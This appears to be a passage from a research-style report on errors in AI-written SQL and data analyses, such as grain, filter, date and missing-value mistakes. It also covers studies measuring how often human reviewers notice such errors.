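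Fixing fan-out, where a join repeats rows, can produce wrong averages. One fix is to summarise a table before joining it, so that each key appears only once. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* warns that this goes wrong over a long chain of joins if the summary is an average, since an average of averages isn't the overall average. According to the paper, business reporting tools that summarise first support only a single join for this reason. Keeping a sum and a count for each key avoids the problem, because the query can then divide the total sum by the total count.

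### Errors of grain in practice

Ma and colleagues found that an agent had averaged averages in a failed run on book reviews. The agent had to find which decade of publication had the highest average rating, among decades with at least ten rated books. It averaged each book's ratings, then averaged the results within each decade, so a book with one review counted as much as a book with hundreds. It should have averaged all the ratings in each decade directly. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would have seen the name of a decade, with no number that might look suspicious.

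The study doesn't show how often this happens. Ma and colleagues classify the book example as an incorrect plan, a category that appeared in 31% of 196 wrong answers. They define incorrect implementation, which appeared in 57%, to include dividing by the number of distinct items instead of the number of records, which is also a grain error. Both categories include many unrelated faults, such as failing to extract a date from text.

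Sometimes the question doesn't specify the grain. Xu and colleagues asked four models for the "average rental price per day" of films, by age rating. That request has two reasonable readings. Suppose one film costs 6 dollars for two days and another costs 6 dollars for six days. Averaging their daily prices of 3 dollars and 1 dollar gives 2 dollars. Dividing the average price by the average rental length gives 6/4, or 1.50 dollars.

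On the sample database they used, the choice reverses a ranking:

| Age rating | Average of the films' daily prices | Average price divided by average duration |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.668 | 0.597 |
| PG | 0.642 | 0.600 |
| R | 0.662 | 0.616 |

Films rated G are the most expensive of the three groups by one method and the cheapest by the other, though no figure changes by more than about 11%. All four models averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice of method, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the other calculation.

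The difference can be much smaller. In a query on financial transactions, Xu and colleagues compared each transaction with an average for its type. That average could count every transaction once or give more weight to transactions with more measurements. For one transaction, the ratio was 2.04796 or 2.05000 depending on the method, so no reviewer could tell from the number which one the model had used.

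It therefore matters a great deal whether the model mentions the choice. Across 204 requests that left part of a calculation open, such as how to treat ties or missing values, the four models mentioned the choice 38% to 70% of the time. Their prompt had asked them to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle, so users who don't give that instruction may be told less often.

An error of this type can survive close reading. Xu and colleagues recall an influential study which concluded that high public debt slows economic growth. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. With every year counted equally and errors in the data corrected, average growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. The data corrections account for part of that difference.

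## Wrong filters and wrong populations

A query can join its tables correctly and count every order once but still average the wrong orders. The error is a wrong filter if the intended records were the right ones but the condition selects others, and a wrong population if the condition works as intended but the question is about other records.

To see a wrong filter in the shop, suppose that when a customer returns an order, the shop changes its status to "refunded". It also adds a row with the status "refund" and a negative amount for the money it pays back. The model wants only completed orders and tries to exclude everything else:

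```sql
WHERE orders.status NOT IN ('cancelled', 'refund')
```

This removes the negative rows but keeps the 100 refunded orders, which averaged 60 euros.

A query can also select the wrong population. Suppose the orders table also has a column for the sales channel, where "retail" means the web shop and "trade" means the order desk for businesses. The model interprets "retail customers" as people who bought through the web shop, so it writes `orders.channel = 'retail'` instead of `customers.type = 'retail'`. The query returns all 1,000 orders that the owner asked about, but it also returns 50 orders that wholesale customers placed through the web shop, which averaged 200 euros.

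| Query | Orders | Total (euros) | Average (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50.00 |
| Wrong filter | 1,100 (10% too high) | 56,000 (12% too high) | 50.91 (2% too high) |
| Wrong population | 1,050 (5% too high) | 60,000 (20% too high) | 57.14 (14% too high) |

In general, adding $k$ records with an average of $m$ to $n$ records with an average of $\mu$ changes the average by

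$$\frac{k\,(m-\mu)}{n+k}$$

As with fan-out, the refunded orders barely change the average because they are close to typical. They distort the count more than the wholesale orders do because there are twice as many of them. Neither type of error is always larger, and the same wrong condition can slightly change the answer to one question and greatly change the answer to another.

### Telling the two apart

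Nobody can observe what a model meant, so in practice reviewers have to judge its intent from its written plan or explanation. The filter is wrong if the query returns records that don't match that description, and the population is wrong if the records match the description but the description doesn't match the question. This test can fail because the explanation may misdescribe the code, as in Dutta and Moharir's trial accounts.

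The difference affects who can catch the error. In the refund example, the explanation reads "completed orders", which is what the owner asked for, so she would see no sign of the error there. In the wholesale example, it reads "orders placed through the retail channel". An owner who can't read SQL could still object to that if she knows wholesale customers also use the web shop.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu et al.) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for labelling agents' mistakes. A wrong population counts as an error of statistical or domain reasoning, unless the agent understood the concept and made a concrete mistake in the code, which counts as a coding error.

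Some errors could be either a wrong filter or a wrong population, because the two mistakes can produce the same code and the same result. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, describe questions from BIRD about which Formula 1 drivers finished a race. The human-written reference queries leave out drivers with a status such as "+1 Lap", who finished one lap behind the leader. The filter is wrong if the person who wrote the query wanted every finisher and didn't know about this status, but the population is wrong if she believed that lapped drivers don't count as finishers.

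Stanford CS145's *LLMs and SQL*, a set of teaching notes from a database course, has another borderline case. It gives two valid queries for finding users of a music service who never listened to Taylor Swift, one returning four users and the other returning one. A query that checks songs one at a time keeps anyone who has played a song by another artist, even if they have also played hers. A query that removes everyone who has played her songs keeps only people who never have. Checking songs one at a time is a filter error if the model describes the result as "users who never played Taylor Swift". If the model describes it as "users who play other artists", the query may be correct for that description, but the population is wrong. The notes recommend writing the definition down before choosing a query.

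In *Ambig-DS* (2026), agents couldn't reliably detect when they should ask for such a definition. The paper slightly changed existing data science tasks to leave the target or the objective open, and an agent could then produce coherent work for a plausible target that nobody intended. The tests cover only these two kinds of ambiguity, both created on purpose, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

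Sometimes the wrong population comes from the company's own tables. Anthropic (2026), describing how its staff use Claude for data questions, notes that tables built for less technical colleagues often overlap and have inconsistent definitions. If one table counts a customer as active after any order and another only after an order in the past 90 days, a model that picks the wrong table will analyze the wrong customers even if every filter it writes is correct.

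### What the code can't show

A reviewer who reads the filter `orders.channel = 'retail'` sees a real column, a real value and a word from the owner's question. To reject the filter, she has to know that channel and customer type are different things, which isn't in the query.

The audit by Jin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this is so. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD and sorted them by what it takes to detect them:

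| What a checker needs | Share of the flawed examples |
|---|---|
| The question and the query | 29% |
| The data or the design of the tables | 58% |
| Knowledge of the subject | 11% |
| The question itself is ambiguous | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one example can have several errors. They cover joins and other faults as well as filters. Still, errors that required looking at the data appeared in twice as many examples as errors that a careful reader could find in the query.

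A careful reader could find the error in a query that uses `BETWEEN`, which includes both end points, when the question asks for values strictly between them. A missing filter in queries about California schools is harder to find. The table has rows for schools and rows for whole school districts, and only the column `rtype` distinguishes them. The people who prepared the data had labelled this column "unuseful", and five reference queries leave out the condition `rtype = 'S'`. Someone who reads the query and the column descriptions would have no reason to look for that condition.

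One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12. A note supplied with the question defines this as "K-12", so the query uses the K-12 column, which includes kindergarten and is therefore the wrong population. Spotting the error takes knowledge of the subject. An American teacher would probably see it at once, while a database expert from another country might not.

These queries had already passed an expert's review before Jin and colleagues examined them, so errors in simple conditions can get past people who read SQL well. We can't calculate a miss rate from this, because nobody knows how many other errors the first review caught.

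### Spellings and synonyms

A filter for a value that doesn't exist in the column is usually easy to notice because it returns an empty result. According to *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025), if a condition is incomplete, redundant or otherwise wrong but breaks no database rule, recognising the error takes knowledge of both the question and the tables.

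A value that matches only some of the intended rows is more dangerous than one that matches none. Suppose the shop changed its checkout software in November, and the new software writes "complete" instead of "completed". This affects 200 of the 1,000 orders, and because they include the Christmas shopping, they averaged 65 euros. The filter `status = 'completed'` now gives

$$\frac{50{,}000 - 13{,}000}{1{,}000 - 200} = 46.25$$

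If the change had come a year earlier, the query would have found nothing and the owner would have seen a blank.

A model that looks at the first rows of a table before writing its query may see only January orders, all with the old spelling. Yan and colleagues designed RADAR to account for this limit. RADAR rejects a filter value as absent only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which it checks by comparing the list's length with the number of distinct values in the column. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if the complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", but lets the query run if it has only a partial preview.

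That check wouldn't help the shop. "Completed" is in the column, so the filter passes, and somebody still has to notice that "complete" means the same thing. This may be one reason errors of scope or selection fell so little under RADAR.

Conditions that exclude records fail by keeping too many records. If the model writes `customers.type <> 'business'` but the table calls these customers "wholesale", the condition removes nobody. The result can't be empty, and the code appears to remove business customers deliberately. If the 50 web orders were the only wholesale orders that year, the average would be 57.14 euros, the same as with the wrong population. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the number alone which of the two errors occurred.

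Wrong filters are common. *UniQL* (2026) compares models across versions of SQL and found that errors in values and filters were the largest group in seven versions, including the widely used MySQL and SQLite. *TAHOE* (2026) counts incorrect filters among the errors that are detected only by comparison with a known correct answer or by a person checking the query.

### Dates

The shop's correct query keeps orders with a date between 2025-01-01 and 2025-12-31. This works if the column stores only the date. If it also stores the time, many databases read the second date as midnight at the start of 31 December and drop almost all orders from that day. Jin and colleagues found this mistake in four reference queries from Spider 2.0-Snow, another public test set.

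The error barely changes the average over a whole year. If the shop had three orders of 40 euros on the last day, the average becomes 49,880/997, or 50.03 euros. But if the owner asks only for sales on 31 December, the same kind of condition returns almost nothing.

A query can also apply a date condition to one table and forget the other. Suppose the shop sent a catalogue to 800 retail customers on 1 January 2025, and the owner asks what share of them ordered that year. The answer is 400 out of 800, or 50%. The model writes:

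```sql
-- Wrong
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT orders.customer_id) * 1.0
       / COUNT(DISTINCT mailings.customer_id)
FROM mailings
LEFT JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = mailings.customer_id
WHERE mailings.sent_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'

-- Right: the join also limits the orders
LEFT JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = mailings.customer_id
  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
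```

The wrong version limits the mailings to 2025 but includes orders from any year. Another 120 people on the list bought something in 2023 or 2024 and nothing since, so the query counts 520 buyers and returns 65%. A reviewer who scans the code for the right year will find it in the mailings filter. Vermorel's *AI-Generated SQL Failure Modes* describes the same fault in conversion rates, where a query matches conversions from all time against one quarter's events.

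If the model tries the obvious fix of adding the order dates to the `WHERE` clause instead of the join, the error gets worse, because the filter also removes everyone who didn't order in 2025. The result is then 400 out of 400 people, or 100%, which the owner is likely to notice is wrong.

Whether leaving out the second date condition is an error depends on how the tables are joined. If each order had a catalogue code from the mailing and the query matched on it, older orders would drop out without that condition. So a reviewer can't just require a date condition on every table.

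A filter can also have the right condition but run at the wrong step. Databases and analysts often move a filter earlier in a query to save work, which is called filter pushdown. OpenAI lists pushdown mistakes among common failures that can silently invalidate results. Suppose the owner asks how many of her 400 customers in 2025 were new. The query should find each customer's first order ever, then count only the first orders from 2025. If it filters for 2025 first, every customer's earliest remaining order falls in 2025, and all 400 look new.

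### Wrong denominators

The population also determines the denominator of a share or rate. In 2025, 100 retail customers ordered more than once, which is 25% of the 400 who ordered at all and 12.5% of the 800 on the mailing list. If the owner asks what share of her customers came back for a second order, she could mean either, and both figures are believable for a small shop.

Percentage changes have the same problem. One BIRD question asks by what percentage one racing speed exceeded another, and the reference query divides the difference by the higher speed instead of the lower one. With speeds of 220 and 200, this gives 9.1% instead of 10%.

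A model can also leave out the denominator of a rate. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, asked an agent based on GPT-4o for the road intersections with the highest fatality rate. The agent ranked them by total deaths, which favours busy intersections. The intersections and deaths are real, and the list would look reasonable to most people who know the city, since they have heard of the busy intersections.

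This was one of 236 requests about finance, staffing and public safety. All the queries ran, but the researchers judged that 153 of them (65%) didn't express what the request meant. Most of these failures concern which records qualify:

- In 28%, the model turned a comparative word into an arbitrary threshold, so that "unusually large withdrawals" became withdrawals above 10,000.
- In 26%, it reduced a process to a single record. An account with a "sustained negative balance" became any account with a balance below zero.
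- In 19%, it ignored an official definition, for example by guessing the amount at which a transaction becomes reportable.

By the test above, these are mostly wrong populations, because the conditions work as written. Many of the requests used words that have no single correct translation, so the 65% is not an error rate for clear questions. The researchers defined "unusually large" as more than two standard deviations above the average, which is one choice among several. Their corrected fatality rate divides deaths by collisions, but a traffic planner might prefer deaths per vehicle, which would need traffic counts as well as collision records.

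In *The trap of data analysis*, Bock asks how anyone would know if an analysis gave a brand's market share as 21% when it was really 12%. Bock founded a company that sells analysis software, so he has an interest in doubting general-purpose assistants. But his reasoning holds for any survey that a company commissions to learn something it doesn't know, because the people who ordered it have little to compare the result with.

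### Missing values

Filters can drop rows with null, the marker for a missing value, which surprises many people. The condition `status <> 'cancelled'` drops orders with no status as well as cancelled ones, because a comparison with null isn't true in SQL. The CS145 notes also warn about a worse problem with `NOT IN`, which keeps no rows if the list of values to exclude contains even one null.

Surveys often use numeric codes in place of missing answers. A negative number such as −1 may stand for "not applicable", and other codes for "refused" or "don't know". An analyst has to exclude these codes before calculating anything, and a mistake changes who is in the analysis. If the analysis treats a missing-answer code as someone's income, the filter is wrong, even when the query has no `WHERE` clause.

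In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured errors in this kind of work using data from Next Steps, a British study that has followed a group of people from age 14 to 32. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because rules on personal data usually forbid researchers to send such records to an outside company.

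Each model acted as an agent that wrote and ran code in the statistical language R. It received the raw files, descriptions of the variables and detailed instructions, and had to prepare data in 20 tasks. The tasks covered 102 variables, such as income, education and housing, often combined from several rounds of interviews. Each model tried each task three times. The researchers compared the results with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared and checked. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a numerical variable had to match almost exactly.

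All but one of the models produced nearly all of the variables, but many were wrong. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 99.7% of the variables, and 13.8% of those were wrong. The weakest of these models, Ministral 3 14B, produced 95.4%, and 44.9% of those were wrong. The remaining model never managed to use the agent software and produced no valid output. The others all did well on familiar concepts such as sex and body mass index, but none ever completed the task on housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey.

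Missing values caused a large part of the errors. When the researchers left them out of the comparison, the share of wrong variables fell from 13.8% to 5.6% for Gemma and from 44.9% to 19.5% for Ministral. Some differences in missing values are harmless, such as recording a refusal as "not applicable" when the analysis will exclude both.

Others are not harmless. In one version of the income data, Ministral gave a group of missing values the label "1" instead of "−1", which turned people without an answer into people with an income. The researchers then ran simple regressions, which here estimate the difference in average income at age 32 between two groups. The brackets show the 95% confidence intervals:

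| Groups compared | Correct data (pounds) | Ministral's data (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black African | 54.2 (−6.0 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and others | −38.6 (−64.2 to −12.2) | 10.6 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
| Men and women | 46.1 (25.4 to 66.8) | 38.0 (17.1 to 58.9) |

The first difference could be zero in the correct data, but it looks large and certain in Ministral's. The correct data also show a clear second difference that can't be established from Ministral's data. All of the wrong figures are possible, and a reader could easily think of an explanation for each.

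A second error had a much smaller effect. Ministral handled missing values in the wrong order when it combined people's answers about their sex, so some people lost a value they should have had. Few ended up in the wrong group, and the difference in body mass index between men and women changed only from −0.68 to −0.66.

Gemma's data gave exactly the right result in all six regressions that the researchers ran, but the regressions used variables from tasks that Gemma had completed in all three attempts. They don't show how its errors in housing or education would affect an analysis.

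Nixon and colleagues report that Ministral's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the problems. The study didn't ask human reviewers to look for the errors, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would miss them. Someone who compared the income codes with the original survey might have found the mislabelled group. Repeating the work might not have exposed it, since Ministral passed the comparison on income in two of its three attempts.

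A reviewer normally has no correct dataset to compare against, and most of the cells she sees will be right. Averaged over all variables, 85.5% to 95.6% of cells matched the correct dataset, depending on the model. If 10% of a variable's cells are wrong and she checks the cells for ten randomly chosen people against their original answers, she has a 35% chance of finding no error.

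## What studies of reviewers have measured

At least four experiments have recorded what people do when given AI-written queries or analyses. In the oldest, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues asked people at a university to repair wrong SQL queries. Gu and colleagues tested professional analysts, Virk and Liu tested marketing and sales staff, and Ipeirotis and Zheng tested people who know SQL.

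| Study | Reviewers | What they saw | Their task | Analyses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 26 people, nine of them new to SQL | The question, the tables and a query | Repair the query | All |
| Gu and colleagues | 22 employees of a software company | An explanation, the code, and the original and intermediate tables | Say whether the answer is right, and why | 39 of 52 reviews |
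| Virk and Liu | 10 and then 18 business users who don't program | A written account of methods and results | List the shortcomings | All |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 10 people who know SQL | The question, a query they could edit, and its result | Submit a correct query | Unknown |

Three of these studies prepared people to find errors. Ning and colleagues told participants to fix the queries. Gu and colleagues began with a practice task that contained a mistake, and said that an analysis might have problems even though its code ran. Virk and Liu prepared participants the most. They highlighted a warning on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, asked participants to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and promised the three best reviewers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. People who use AI in their ordinary work usually get none of this, so these studies probably overstate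 how many errors they catch. The participants also worked with unfamiliar data, which has the opposite effect.

Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies. The faulty queries in Ning and colleagues' experiment came from three systems, apparently SmBop, BRIDGE and GAZP, which answered between 54% and 81% of the study's test questions correctly. Gu and colleagues used the 2023 version of Code Interpreter, the part of ChatGPT that ran code. Virk and Liu used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and Ipeirotis and Zheng used GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. Newer models make a different mix of mistakes. But whether someone notices a particular fault in a query shouldn't depend much on which model wrote it, so the results about people should stay valid longer than those about models.

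### Repairing joins, filters and groupings

Only Ning and colleagues report a result for joins. Their participants had 45 minutes each and worked through an average of 22 queries per person, about 570 in total. The queries answered questions from all but the hardest category of Spider, a public test set.

Participants worked with one of four interfaces at a time. One was a plain editor, and the others added a step-by-step explanation with intermediate results, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot that rewrote the query on request. Success rates ranged from 53% with the chatbot to 60% with the diagram, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

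Ning and colleagues labelled each error twice, once by the clause that contained it and once by what the model had misunderstood. A filter for a misspelt status, for example, is both a `WHERE` error and a value error. The paper gives success rates for these labels in two places, in a comparison of interfaces and in a comparison of error types:

| Error | Repaired, from the comparison of interfaces | Repaired, from the comparison of error types |
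|---|---|---|
| **By clause** | | |
| `JOIN` | 40% | 48% |
| `WHERE` (filters) | 46% | 56% |
| `GROUP BY` | 30% | 55% |
| `ORDER BY` (sorting) | 32% | 53% |
| `SELECT` (columns to return) | 61% | 53% |
| **By misunderstanding** | | |
| Wrong table | 36% | 47% |
| Wrong column | 57% | 54% |
| Missing or superfluous clause | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong value | 33% | 61% |
| Wrong condition | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong aggregate function | 27% | 51% |

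The two rankings differ. Errors in `GROUP BY`, which are mostly grain errors, are the hardest to repair among the five clauses in one column and almost the easiest in the other. Wrong values are near the bottom of the six misunderstandings in one column and at the top in the other. Ning and colleagues explain that people do well on wrong values because these errors are in one place and take few steps to fix, which is sensible but fits only one of their two sets of figures.

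The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. Weighting the four interfaces differently can't explain the discrepancy, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values averaged. Repair rates for wrong values ranged from 28% to 45% across the interfaces, so no weighting gives 61%. For `GROUP BY` they ranged from 24% to 38%, so no weighting gives 55%.

The figures must therefore come from different sets of repairs or from different ways of counting. Ning and colleagues say they drew random samples of equal size from each interface for their statistical tests, but they don't give the size, which may have been small. In their breakdown by difficulty, every rate is a multiple of 1/14 (64% is 9/14, 71% is 10/14), which suggests 14 queries per interface, or 56 in total. Two random samples of 56 would usually differ by no more than about 18 percentage points. Chance could then explain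 the gap of eight points for joins, but probably not the gaps of 25 points for `GROUP BY` and 28 for wrong values.

The studies may also have counted queries with several errors differently. Such queries are harder to repair. In the comparison of interfaces, most error types have a success rate below the overall 56%, as would happen if a query with three errors were counted under each of the three. The rates in the other column cluster around 53%, so that study may have counted these queries another way.

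In both columns, participants repaired join errors less often than filter errors, by six and eight points, and wrong tables less often than wrong columns. With samples of this size, either difference could be due to chance. Question difficulty mattered far more than error type. Participants repaired 73% of the queries for easy questions, 63% for medium ones and 30% for hard ones.

The join figures are also weak evidence about wrong join keys, because few of the join errors were of that kind. Ning and colleagues assigned 806 join-error labels to the wrong queries from the three older systems, and only 161 (20%) concerned the column that matched the tables. The rest involved a missing table, a wrong table, or a missing or superfluous join. They had no separate category for fan-out.

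Like any repair rate, these figures don't show how many errors people noticed. Also, every query was wrong, so a participant who saw nothing wrong had good reason to keep looking, which the shop's owner wouldn't have.

Ning and colleagues also excluded queries that participants skipped without changing anything, which were less than 10% of the total. Some participants presumably skipped a query because they could see it was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. Others may have skipped one because it looked fine to them, which is the closest case to missing an error.

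Better tools may raise repair rates more than Ning and colleagues found. Ipeirotis and Zheng review a study of 30 people in which participants completed 85% of their tasks with the SQLucid interface, 67% with the step-by-step tool and 56% with the chatbot. They also describe an earlier trial of the step-by-step tool in which some participants struggled to follow its explanations of joins. That trial is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the low repair rates for joins.

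### Noticing wrong filters and wrong grain

Gu and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people notice errors, because their participants didn't know which analyses were wrong. They started with 660 questions that data scientists had written about public datasets. GPT-4 attempted them all, and Code Interpreter then attempted 50 that GPT-4 had got wrong. The flawed tasks came from the 22 that Code Interpreter also got wrong.

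Participants imagined that an intern had given the question to an AI assistant and wasn't sure about the answer. They also had a fuller description of the analysis's goal. Each spent about 40 minutes on one to four tasks and talked through their reasoning. Their coding experience varied widely, and 13 of the 22 knew at most the basics of programming.

The study describes how people work, and gives no detection rates. However, an appendix lists the steps in all 52 reviews and marks every point at which someone noticed a possible problem. The table below counts the reviews with at least one such mark and sorts the tasks by the type of error:

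| Type of error | What the assistant did | Reviews in which the analyst noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Ranked Nivea products but left out the brand "Nivea Men" | 4 of 4 |
| Filter | Ranked television frequencies but ignored valid ones stored in other columns | 4 of 4 |
| Filter and population | Ranked Bollywood films by return, but kept unusable budgets and films from elsewhere | 4 of 5 |
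| Filter and grain | Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings instead of flights | 4 of 5 |
| Grain | Counted returned units instead of different products | 2 of 4 |
| Grain | Looked for the cheapest single flight instead of the time of day with the lowest average price | 3 of 6 |
| Misread column | Treated a column that marks hotels on the 2021 list as their 2021 rank | 5 of 6 |
| Calculation | Calculated percentages of the wrong total | 2 of 5 |
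| None | Two correct analyses | 6 of 13 |

Analysts noticed a possible problem in all eight reviews of the two pure filter errors, but in only five of ten reviews of the two pure grain errors. They also raised a problem in six of 13 reviews of correct analyses, so they suspected analyses with the wrong grain about as often as correct ones. These results are the most direct comparison of filter and grain errors in the four studies, and they suggest that grain errors are harder to notice.

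The evidence is thin, though. A mark shows that someone noticed a possible problem, which may not have been the real one. This makes mixed errors hard to interpret. In the flight-counting task, two of the four analysts who noticed something reacted to the order of the filters, and one of those two later questioned the grouping as well. A review without a mark isn't necessarily a miss either. The appendix uses the same label for verdicts of "correct" and "wrong", so the analyst may have gone straight to the right conclusion. Of the 11 unmarked reviews of flawed analyses, ten ended in a verdict and one ran out of time.

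The assistant also stated its assumptions more clearly in some tasks than in others. In the hotel task, it wrote that it was "assuming" the column held the 2021 rank. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the assistant stated such assumptions clearly. The result of five out of six therefore depends partly on that statement, and more people might miss the same mistake if the model made it without comment.

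Taken literally, the intern's question in the percentage task asks for the number of shows in each language as a percentage of all shows in that genre, which is what the assistant calculated. Gu and colleagues count this as an error because they wanted each language's percentages to add up to 100 across the genres. One participant found the mismatch by comparing the assistant's steps with the fuller description of the goal. Someone who relied on the question alone could reasonably have accepted the answer, so the result of two out of five may reflect the wording more than how hard such errors are to see.

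### What made analysts suspicious

In 41 of the 52 reviews, analysts began by reading the assistant's explanation or code to see what it had done, often using the data tables for support. But they often became suspicious because something in the data or the result contradicted what they knew.

One participant thought that "2800 flights felt like a lot" for a single day and went back to check the assistant's steps. The assistant had made an error of grain by counting rows in a table of bookings, where the same flight appears many times. If each flight had appeared only twice, the count might not have looked strange.

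Another participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Because the result named individual films, it was immediately clear that the analysis covered the wrong set, and no arithmetic was needed. If the question had been about the average return of Bollywood films, the answer would have been a single percentage that didn't show which films were included.

In the Nivea task, an analyst saw that more than five products in the original table had the top rating of 5, but the assistant's top five included products with lower ratings. The two tables couldn't both be right if they covered the same products, so the analyst traced the result back through the intermediate data and code to find out why. A colleague noticed that the Nivea Men products were missing, filtered the original table by brand and looked at individual items.

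Other participants started by checking the assistant's method. One listed the steps needed to answer the question about cheap flights, compared them with the assistant's steps, and found that the assistant had never calculated an average. This approach exposes a missing step even when the result looks normal, but it requires a reviewer who could have planned the analysis.

A check can also falsely reassure a reviewer. In the percentage task, an analyst said it would be reassuring to see the figures add up to 100%. The assistant's figures added up to 100% across the languages within a genre, but not across the genres within a language, so the check would have passed or failed depending on which way the analyst added.

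Gu and colleagues describe two people who examined a faulty analysis with some care and still accepted it:

- **A program manager who mainly used spreadsheets** reviewed the task about returned products. He or she looked through the original orders, then used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the manager accepted it. But the expectation came from the same steps that counted units instead of products.
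- **A software engineer with 15 years' experience** reviewed the task about incoming flights. The engineer was sceptical at first because the result table showed too little, but after comparing the explanation and code with the data decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

Both errors involve grain, because each analysis counted the wrong thing. They are only two cases, but they show that people can miss such errors while reading the code and looking at the data. The engineer, who missed one of these errors, caught another grain error in the task about cheap flights, noticing from the code that the assistant hadn't properly taken the time of day into account.

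### Missing steps in a written explanation

The business users in Virk and Liu's study had only the written explanation to work with. All eight tasks concerned 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television maker. They covered questions such as why sales peaked on certain dates and how to set prices and advertising to sell more.

The ten people in the initial survey gave eight answers each and named 79 flaws in total, about one per answer. Many flaws were each named by only one participant, and the group found none consistently. Some criticisms were mistaken. For example, one participant wanted to test the model on more data than it was trained on, which would usually make the model worse.

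The flaws that participants missed were not especially technical. Most did not object that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. About seven in ten of the flaws they did find concerned data science, a field none of them had worked in.

Virk and Liu found that participants were more likely to flag a wrong step than a missing one. In the clearest case, the model had to add variables that might help predict sales. It left out variables for the delayed effect of advertising, such as when a campaign one week brings in customers the next, and no participant named the missing variables.

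In the Nivea task, by contrast, all four analysts noticed a problem, although that error was also an omission. They could see the missing products in the original table. The business users had to think of the missing holidays and advertising effects themselves, because the text they read mentioned neither. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the different results.

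People can also overlook something that the text states openly. In one task, the model looked for the best marketing plan only within the range of past spending. None of the ten participants objected that the company could spend more than it had before. Virk and Liu count this as a failure to think critically. A statistician might defend the restriction, because a model trained on past data gives little information about spending levels outside that data, but the participants should at least have questioned it.

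Sometimes the result was reported in a form that people couldn't easily judge. The explanation of a model that predicts sales gave a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. This measure averages the squares of the prediction errors, so it isn't in units of sales. Its square root, about 11,600, is in those units, and a manager could compare it with a typical week's sales. A chief marketing officer in the survey complained that no data or illustration supported the result. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show whether the predictions were any good.

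### One price out of a range

Virk and Liu then tested whether a different layout would help. They gave 18 new participants explanations divided into numbered steps. For half of the tasks, each step also listed two alternatives the model could have chosen, such as another way to measure prediction errors.

The layout made a large difference to only one flaw. The question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. The model calculated sales only at 1,000 dollars, which doesn't show whether another price, such as 900 or 1,150 dollars, would have been better.

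| What participants read | Participants who found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Readers could find the flaw by comparing the question with the answer, without knowing any statistics. Half of the people who read ordinary paragraphs missed it, despite the warning and the bonus.

These results are weak evidence that numbered steps help and alternatives distract. The survey of 18 people used new AI responses, so participants who read paragraphs and those who read steps weren't looking at the same text. The comparison between the two versions with steps is fairer, but it involves only 18 people. If the alternatives had no effect, a gap at least as large as eight against four would still occur about 13% of the time. On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though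 these flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

The miss rate for a single flaw was 11% in one format and 56% in another, so a ranking of error types could change if a tool presented the same errors differently.

The study excluded the code, so its results can't be used to rank errors in it. A faithful explanation could reveal a wrong join key, but the tasks didn't test this because they used one shared table.

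### Wrong answers from people who know SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng measured the errors that remain after people who can read the query have checked it. They hired 20 analysts and graduate students through a freelancing site and paid each $100 regardless of accuracy. Ten used a commercial tool that writes SQL, and ten wrote their queries by hand. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD.

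| Final answer | With the AI tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong but plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Error message when run | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but impossible to classify | 4 | 2 |

People with the AI tool got 46% of the questions right, against 64% for those who worked by hand. With so few participants, this difference could be chance, and the tool timed out on 11 of one person's 12 questions. The share of normal-looking answers that were wrong matters more to a manager. Excluding answers that Ipeirotis and Zheng couldn't classify, that share was 34 of 89 (38%) with the AI tool and 26 of 103 (25%) by hand, so people who wrote every line themselves also missed errors.

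The miss rate is unknown, because Ipeirotis and Zheng didn't record the model's original queries, only what participants finally submitted.

The study documents one filter error in detail. Participants had to count the authors named Adam, and the reference answer is 21. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a query with the condition `LIKE '%Adam%'`, or a case-insensitive version of it. The percent sign stands for any characters, so the query also counted people such as Abigail Adams and returned 39. Someone who doesn't know the database would have no reason to doubt that number. A list of the names would have exposed the error, but participants only had to give a count.

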